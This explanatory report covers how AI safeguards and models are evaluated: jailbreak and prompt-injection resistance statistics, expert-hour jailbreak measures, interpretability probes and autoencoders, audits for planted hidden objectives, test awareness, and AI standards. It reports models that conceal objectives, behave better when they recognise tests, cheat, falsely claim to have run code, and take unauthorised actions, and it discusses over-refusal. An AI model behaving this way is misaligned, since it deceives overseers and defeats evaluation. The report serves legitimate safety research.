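If a safeguard stops 99.9 percent of attempts and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63 percent. It is under 10 percent with 100 attempts and over 99 percent with 5,000.

Small differences between high scores matter because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 27 attempts to succeed at the old rate and about 476 at the new one.

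Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the probability that at least one succeeds. If the 1,000 attempts are 10 ideas, each with 100 rewordings that succeed or fail together, that probability falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent. The developer can lower it further by banning the account after the first few suspicious requests.

Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker starts with a success rate of 0.1 percent but learns enough from the failures to double it after every 200 attempts, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 rises to 99.8 percent. Attackers also learn from each other, so once one publishes a working method, the next may succeed on the first try. The 63 percent figure is therefore too high for a casual attacker who pastes in variations of one prompt, and probably too low for the patient, skilled attackers whom safeguards are usually meant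 to stop, if the developer fails to cut them off.

A tester can avoid assuming independence by counting whole campaigns instead of single attempts. OpenAI does this with automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies over a conversation. The attackers get *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The result still depends on how good the attackers are, but it is much closer to what a developer needs to know than the single-attempt average.

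### Effort as a measure of strength

Red teaming can prove that a flaw exists but not that there are none, because a failed search shows only that particular people, with a certain amount of time and access, did not find one. The upper bound on the failure rate that evaluators calculate from a run of clean trials doesn't help here, because it is valid only for a random sample. Anthropic was careful about this when it described a newer version of its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. It reported the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it had tested and no universal jailbreak "yet". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) goes further and says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

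The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These extracted forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given it. Every system would have failed a pass-or-fail test, so the results would not have distinguished weak safeguards from strong ones. AISI therefore reports how much expert time each jailbreak took, much as manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled burglar with good tools.

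AISI's best-known result compares two leading models released six months apart. Getting the older one to comply with requests related to biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes. The newer one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, gave further comparisons that show how uneven the progress has been:

| Comparison | Better defended | Less well defended |
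|---|---|---|
| Newer and older model, biological misuse | More than 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Biological misuse and other harmful content | About 5 hours | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different developers | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |
| Closed and open-weight models | Baseline | About 15 times easier |

The 40-fold figure reflects a real improvement, but it is a poor estimate of how much safeguards in general have improved. The UK government was too generous in presenting it as an improvement "between model generations", because it comes from one pair of models in one of the most heavily defended subjects. A flaw that was already public was enough to break the older model, whereas the expert had to invent a new attack for the newer one, so part of the difference reflects what happened to be on the internet at the time.

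Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do badly, and more red teaming won't fix this. Users can cheaply remove a model's refusal training and switch off any outside filter, and the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

AISI found almost no sign that safeguards improve automatically as models become more capable. Using data from a public attack competition run with Gray Swan, it compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work the developer puts into them. A company that has protected one model well may therefore protect the next one badly if it is short of staff or in a hurry.

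Measuring safeguards in expert hours has its own problems. The figure depends on who the expert is, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. It also measures the time needed to find a jailbreak, but once someone has posted the jailbreak, reusing it may take seconds. As automated attackers take over more of the search, a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break might take a criminal one night of computing. Testers will need to report the computing used as well as human time.

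Even so, delaying attackers can give defenders time to prepare. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that a dangerous ability exists but most attackers cannot yet use it easily. The buffer shrinks as other developers learn to build equally capable models without the same safeguards.

The AISI series may be difficult to continue. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* listed no second Trends Report as of late November 2026. Developers publish newer figures, but these measure something else. OpenAI, for instance, reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates are useful, but they cannot be converted into expert hours.

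AISI also depends on companies' goodwill, because it has no legal power to make them share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. AISI has tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so access has not ended entirely. But if developers choose which models to submit, a rising trend could just mean that they are submitting the well-defended ones.

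### Narrow searches

A red team can find flaws only where the organiser lets it look. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covered five questions and one product, the desktop version of its coding tool Codex. A serious flaw in ChatGPT, or a method that needed several separate conversations, would not have qualified for the top prize. A narrow target makes results easier to compare and keeps the exercise manageable, but an unclaimed prize would provide almost no evidence about the company's other products.

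The choice of testers also limits which failures a red team finds. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's AI red team, stressed the need for diverse testers, especially now that models handle images and sound as well as text. A team of English-speaking security engineers may never think of the questions a nurse would ask, or notice failures that occur only in Hindi. Vetting and secrecy agreements keep dangerous findings from people who would misuse them, but they also reduce the number of people who can test and limit what the public learns.

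Outsiders who find a flaw on their own may not know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that AI lacked software security's established rules for disclosure. A flaw in a model can affect its developer and every company that has built a product on the model. Several speakers also wanted legal protection for researchers who test models without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI have since opened reporting channels, which solve part of the disclosure problem for their own models.

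### Narrow repairs and over-refusal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past those safeguards. The researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

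Anthropic argues that the flaw was minor because, in its tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Such a finding would rate at or near zero on the severity scale the company drafted afterwards. The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic had just lost its best model for nearly three weeks, so it had an obvious interest in a scale that rates such findings low.

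To fix this, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Neither that figure nor a retest that only repeated the original attack would show how well the classifier handles a related technique that was absent from its training. A better response is to look for the weakness behind the attack. Anthropic did this after the government testers found their universal jailbreak, redesigning part of its safeguards instead of only patching the exploit.

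The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Tightening a safeguard usually has this effect, and because attackers are rare, the harmless requests blocked can far outnumber the malicious ones. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that catches it but also blocks 1 percent of harmless requests will block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one. Such mistakes, known as over-refusal, have an economic cost and give users a reason to switch to a model with weaker protection.

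Developers sometimes block legitimate requests deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. At launch, Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026). In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut the number of biology requests it diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

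A model can become safer without refusing more requests. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refused fewer harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests, so every retest after a repair should also include a large set of harmless requests that resemble the attack.

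## How interpretability examines a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers study the calculations behind a model's output, hoping to find evidence of a problem even when the answers look fine. Evaluators and red teams judge a model by its output, so they miss any behaviour their prompts fail to trigger.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations depend on the text, while the model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that researchers often study, has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers per token. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 655 million unlabeled numbers.

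To interpret a model's activations, researchers usually assume that a concept such as "this is a test" corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The further an activation points in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. This assumption works surprisingly often, but nobody knows how much of a model's computation it covers.

### Four methods

A linear probe is the simplest tool. A researcher collects examples of two kinds of answer, such as honest and deceptive ones, records the activation *h* for each, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* that separate the two groups. To calculate the score *w*·*h* + *b* for a new answer, the probe multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *w*, adds up the results, and then adds *b*. If *h* is (2, −1, 3), *w* is (0.5, 1, 1) and *b* is −2, the score is 1 − 1 + 3 − 2 = 1. A score above a chosen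 threshold raises an alarm. Calculating the score takes so little compute that a developer can run a probe on every answer.

Probes can easily pick up the wrong pattern. If all the deceptive examples are role-plays and all the honest ones are quiz answers, the probe may detect role-play rather than deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar warning that probes for test awareness may respond to the format of a prompt instead. Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use.

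A researcher who trains a probe must already know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round this. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of "features":

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction representing a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature at this token. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training pushes almost all the strengths to zero while keeping the sum close to *h*. Researchers name each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, that model's features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

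The names researchers give to the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds are guesses, and an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which ones an SAE should find. Three of the four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. In a real model the true features are unknown, so a researcher who saw only the 71 percent might wrongly conclude that the SAE had worked well.

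Probes and SAEs describe an activation at one point in the model. An attribution graph traces how features in early layers contribute to later ones and to the output. To build one, a researcher chooses a prompt and an output token, then replaces parts of the model with a more readable approximation built from features. The researcher calculates how much each feature contributes to later ones and removes the weak links, which leaves a diagram of the main steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

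However, each graph explains only one prompt, and the approximation leaves out part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Replacing Texas with California was an intervention. The most common kind is steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the model's activation *h* as it runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. The direction is often the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. If the model's behaviour changes, and a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the concept probably plays a causal role.

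Steering can mislead too. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) proposes the method for audits but acknowledges that it assumes concepts are linear and that a steering strength tuned on one set of prompts may not suit another. A steering vector may also include concepts other than the intended one, and steering strongly enough will turn almost any model's output into gibberish.

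### How often a probe's alarm is right

Deceptive answers are presumably rare in ordinary use, which is a serious problem for a probe that looks excellent in testing. Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of honest ones. If half the answers in a test are deceptive, 99 percent of the alarms will be right. Now suppose the developer runs the probe on a million real answers, of which 1 in 10,000 is deceptive:

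| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 1 percent, are correct. To make half of them correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, to 0.01 percent, without missing any more deception.

The error rates in this example are realistic. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that their probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary chats. They concluded that this performance was not good enough for a robust defence.

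Such a probe would still help reviewers decide what to check. They could find 95 of the 100 deceptive answers by reading about 10,000 answers instead of a million. They could also run a slower, more expensive test on the flagged answers. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 90 deceptive and 100 honest answers would remain, so nearly half of the answers still flagged would be deceptive. A second probe trained on the same examples probably wouldn't achieve this, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

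Probes are also useful for comparing versions of a model. If a probe flags 3 percent of a fixed set of prompts in the new version and flagged 1 percent in the old one, something has changed, even if nobody can tell which flags are correct.

An alarm is much more likely to be correct when there was already some reason for suspicion. If other evidence puts the chance that an answer is deceptive at 10 percent, an alarm from the same probe raises it to about 91 percent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.6 percent.

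A developer should avoid training the model to make the probe's alarms stop. The alarms may stop because the model has become honest, or because its deception now takes a form the probe misses.

### Searching for a planted objective

The false-alarm calculation assumes that somebody knows what to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether people could find a problem without knowing this. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was that graders gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws and trained it to conceal this. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests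 that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from the grader rather than a set of separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read answers, and did not find it. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and wrote prompts designed to reveal the objective.

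The experiment is good evidence that a well-equipped auditor can find a hidden objective, but rather weak evidence about how much interpretability or any other tool contributed. The losing team had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals, and searching the training data is a powerful method by itself. Because only one team was restricted in this way, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of access or rule out that this team was unlucky.

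Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools separately in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. The auditors were AI agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Every agent could chat with its target, and most had one extra tool. Each agent submitted 10 guesses about the planted behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated each combination of model and tool 16 times.

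| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many openings for the target to continue as raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts for the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with the first words fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools read activations. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but on the models with the strongest training against confession, agents did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

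Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time investigating them. In a model that cheated on programming tests, an SAE found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agents went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can surface the right evidence but the investigator still doesn't reach the right conclusion.

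SAEs did help in one case. Agents with chat alone found a planted hostility to AI regulation in 1 run out of 16, while agents with an SAE found it in 8, but two of the black-box tools found it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped detect this. Having the model write users' messages exposed it in 15 runs out of 16 in one version and 14 in another, because the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

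This is a poor result for interpretability as a tool for automated auditors, though a stronger agent than Haiku might make better use of the same readouts. The researchers had planted each behaviour with narrow extra training, which probably makes it easier to find than a fault that arose by accident. The winning "black-box" tools also rely on access that many chatbot customers lack, such as the ability to set the first words of an answer or remove the chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

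### Whether good behaviour depends on a test

Internal evidence has had its greatest practical influence in Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with its models. Anthropic uses it there to deal with models that recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Steering can help with this problem by letting researchers weaken the model's internal representation of "this is a test", run the test again, and see whether the behaviour gets worse.

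Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. In a talk that December, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cited that work as a case where simple steering had beaten more complex methods (Nanda 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and again found modest increases in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

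These experiments estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, but the estimate could be too high or too low. If the suppressed direction also carried some general caution, suppressing it would have made the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to testing. If the suppression was incomplete, the true effect could be larger than the measured one.

Later cards contain considerable evidence that models represent tests internally. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview findings, describes white-box evidence that the model internally represented the possibility of a test, without saying so, in about 29 percent of audit transcripts. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

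Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which converts an activation into a short English description. A Claude-based investigator used it to look for differences between the model's internal state and what the model wrote. In one simulated conversation lasting many months, the model handled an emotionally dependent user well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool's output described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example".

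In another transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. The readouts at that point included the words "never actually ran it in the session". This example is unusually convincing because the session had no tools for running code, so the transcript alone shows that the claim was false. The readouts add evidence that the model invented the result rather than making an honest mistake.

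Anthropic ran this analysis on transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so the examples don't show how often the released version does these things. The model apparently recognised that it was being tested both in some transcripts where it behaved well and in others where it took an unauthorised action.

In the most recent results, interpretability readouts connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. As cheema explains, the 43 percent counts transcripts that scored 6 or more. The figure for Mythos Preview is not comparable because it counted transcripts where the model considered that it might be in a test,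 whether or not this affected a choice.

The 43 percent is based on a judge inferring the connection from descriptions of activations, so it shouldn't be read as the share of good behaviour that would disappear in real use. The score also doesn't measure whether the choice was better or worse than it would otherwise have been, a question that the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did at least address.

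Behavioural tests have also given mixed results on whether telling a model about an evaluation changes what it does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant change when they only told agents about an evaluation. But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that one such line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent in a single environment. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) sensibly concludes that internal recognition of a test is evidence about how the model represents its situation, and becomes useful for an audit when it predicts or explains a measured difference in behaviour.

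Claude models may also share errors when they investigate and judge other Claude models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes an earlier card on this point, noting that agreement between evaluators from one family may reflect shared assumptions. A better check is to try the tools on a model whose internal state is known. For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model to keep test awareness out of its written reasoning but put a § sign in its answer when it was aware of a test. They can use the sign as a label to measure how often an interpretability method detects the unspoken awareness.

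### The dispute over reliability

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attracted much interest partly because they might find concepts that nobody had thought to look for. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training examples. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which were very accurate and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

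*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Simple methods matched SAEs even on tasks that had seemed to suit SAEs, such as spotting poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a plain-language account, the researchers add that SAE-based probes did not consistently beat the alternatives under difficult conditions, where one might have expected SAEs to help. The two projects share some authors, including Nanda, so they are not fully independent.

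Both results mostly concern detection, where a probe has an obvious advantage because the researcher already has a target and labelled examples. They are weaker evidence about discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for other tasks, and the case of the model hostile to AI regulation suggests that SAEs can at least give an investigator a useful lead. The same case also shows that a method requiring fewer resources may do this better.

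Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes". In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post he wrote in a personal capacity, he says he does not expect current lines of research to produce a highly reliable way of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems, with interpretability or anything else. He thinks interpretability is worth funding as one layer among several, because it should increase whatever reliability is achievable. Other layers could include honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into revealing its intentions.

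The post also argues that people apply a double standard when they conclude that only interpretability will do because black-box tests can be fooled, without asking whether interpretability can be fooled too. Later evidence supports this criticism. If an SAE misses most of the true features in artificial data, we can hardly be sure it has found all the dangerous ones in a real model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful and argues that better tools for looking inside models might let people block all jailbreaks systematically and describe what dangerous knowledge a model has. This would be very valuable, since red teams can do neither. Nothing in the 2026 results comes close to it, so his argument supports funding the research but not relying on it yet.

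According to one reply to *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, even a developer who had found a deceptive model might struggle to convince anyone else without behavioural evidence. A board deciding whether to withdraw a profitable product would probably want to see the model do something wrong, and a diagram of its features may not persuade them.

Nanda has responded by shifting his team towards problems with a measurable result on today's models and away from attempts to reverse-engineer a model completely. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for something similar across the whole field, arguing that an interpretability finding can count as an evaluation if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Many published findings would struggle to meet that standard, but it is reasonable, and developers could apply it now.

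### Testing a specific suspicion

Suppose a developer suspects that its model refrains from sabotage only because it recognises the tests. Researchers first write down what they expect to happen if this is true. They find a direction for test awareness using one set of prompts and check it on prompts in a different format. Then they suppress the direction and rerun the sabotage tests. If sabotage rises from 1 percent of runs to 10 percent, but stays at 1 percent when they suppress random directions instead, the result strongly supports the suspicion. If sabotage stays at 1 percent throughout, the suspicion is weaker, provided the researchers can show that the suppression worked.

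Today, internal evidence can do little more than support or weaken a particular explanation of a model's behaviour. It is stronger when researchers predicted the result and confirmed it by intervening. Even then, it needs support from behavioural evidence because, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out, how a model represents its situation, what it writes about it and how it then acts do not reliably correspond one-to-one.

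No current method can certify that a model contains nothing dangerous. A failed search for a feature does not show that the model lacks it, because the feature may be missing from the sparse autoencoder (SAE) or may become active only on inputs that nobody tried. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says that someone who infers absence from a failed search "takes a lower-bound instrument for an upper-bound one". Capability tests have the same limitation.

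A search that finds nothing is more informative if the developer reports how often the same method finds planted problems. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench. If the search would detect it 58 percent of the time, the rate for the best tool, and has no false positives, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5 percent. Against the hardest models, where the average success rate was 22 percent, the chance would fall only to about 8 percent. Outsiders need the developer's detection rates to make even this rough calculation, and they need access to the model's internals to check those rates.

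## What standards settle and what they leave open

Standards give people shared terms and comparable methods, and some also specify which results are acceptable. For example, a standard could require every developer to test its method for finding hidden behaviours on the same set of models with planted behaviours and publish the results. When a search finds no hidden behaviours, outsiders can judge that result only if they know how often the method finds planted ones.

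Comparing incident counts requires shared definitions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published jointly by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one where an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An agent that leaks a file because of a prompt injection falls outside this definition, since an attacker directed it. Two companies with identical logs could therefore report different totals if only one used this definition.

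The title's odd wording comes from a White House order of September 29, 2026, which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that legal definitions stay the same for now, so "SI agent" means the same thing as "AI agent". In November NIST (2026) also published a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, with comments due by December 18.

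Evaluation results are comparable only if every model takes the same test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models in selected areas on non-public data, which developers are less likely to have trained on than a public benchmark.

### Four kinds of standard

A management-process standard covers how a company organises its work. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write most of the EU's technical standards, announced one in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). EN 18286 sets requirements for quality management systems at organisations that provide AI systems. A company could have an excellent quality management system and still build a dangerous model.

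A test-method standard specifies how to measure something. In late November, NIST's AI centre asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was meant to measure this. An agreed method would make such trials easier to compare, but somebody would still have to decide how much help is too much.

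That decision belongs in a performance standard, which sets the result a product must achieve. Almost no such standards exist for frontier AI. The closest equivalents are thresholds that companies set for themselves, such as Anthropic's loosely defined CB-2 threshold for novel biological weapons.

Reporting standards specify what a company must disclose, to whom and how soon. The joint American document is partly a reporting standard, since its ten voluntary practices include notifying the government of incidents and sharing information publicly.

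Buyers and politicians can easily mistake a certificate of good management for evidence that the product is safe, and a company has little reason to correct them.

### From a principle to a test

Take the requirement "assess cyber risk before release". Almost nobody can fail it, because a company whose staff discussed hacking for ten minutes has assessed the risk. Somebody has to make at least seven decisions before an outsider could check compliance:

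| Decision | One possible answer | Why someone might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Which attacker? | A criminal with basic skills who targets a mid-sized company | Expert attackers may do far more damage with the same model |
| What counts as release? | First use by anyone outside the testing team | This delays useful internal work |
| What is the test? | Ten simulated company networks the developer has never seen | A simulation may have no staff to notice an intruder |
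| Under what conditions? | Safeguards off, ordinary hacking tools, ten attempts per network | A real attacker can try for months |
| What counts as success? | The agent retrieves a marked file without cheating | Getting most of the way in may be dangerous too |
| What result is too high? | Success on three or more networks | No theory picks out three |
| What follows? | No release until the safeguards withstand 40 hours of expert attack | Vetted defenders may need the model now |

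With these answers, a second laboratory could repeat the test and would probably reach the same verdict. But the verdict depends heavily on choices that look like technical details, such as the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a model breaks into each network in 20 percent of attempts. With ten attempts, its chance of breaking into a given network at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. It will probably break into eight or nine of the ten networks and fail the standard by a wide margin. If the standard allowed only one attempt per network, the same model would have a 68 percent chance of passing.

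A precise standard therefore moves judgement from each tester to the people who write the standard, so that everyone can see it and it applies equally to all developers. The European Commission uses a checklist with this aim when it reviews draft standards for the EU's AI Act. Under the checklist, tests should be reproducible and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

Much of the existing guidance is far less precise. Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to allocate four responsibilities for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), to give enough resources to the people who hold them, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The code came out in July 2025. More than a year later, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how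 to interpret that one commitment, which includes a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities. A checklist can show whether a company has named a risk owner, but whether its risk culture is healthy will remain a matter of opinion.

### What exists and who has to follow it

Most of the instruments that developers cite are voluntary, and the binding ones are new:

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | If a developer ignores it |
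|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023; voluntary | It may lose customers who want the certificate |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0, from 2023, under revision; voluntary | No federal penalty |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Available since July 2025; voluntary | It must show compliance with the AI Act another way |
| EN 18286 | Legal effect since October 14, 2026; voluntary | It loses a legal presumption in its favour |
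| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026; binding | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027; binding | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international standard for managing AI. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, assesses its risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds, and an outside body can certify that it does so. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include missing a sales target, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 needn't start again, because BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026*,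 the British edition of the new European standard, maps the Act's obligations to their existing system.

NIST's framework sorts risk work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It sets no pass mark. NIST is revising the framework, and the changes the White House ordered in July 2025 include removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but these deletions would not help anyone test a frontier model.

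In the EU, a standard can carry legal weight. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a company follows a "harmonised" standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the company complies with the matching part of the AI Act and bear the burden of proving otherwise. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Only EN 18286 has been cited so far, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, says it takes legal effect on October 14, 2026. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the responsible committee is still developing 35 standards.

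These standards cover high-risk systems, such as AI used as a safety component of a product. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, including frontier models, by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is kept up to date. The Commission directs developers of these models to the code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity.

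The code is voluntary, but it helps developers meet mandatory duties in the Act, which the EU has been able to enforce since August 2026. Uuk (2026) reported in November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

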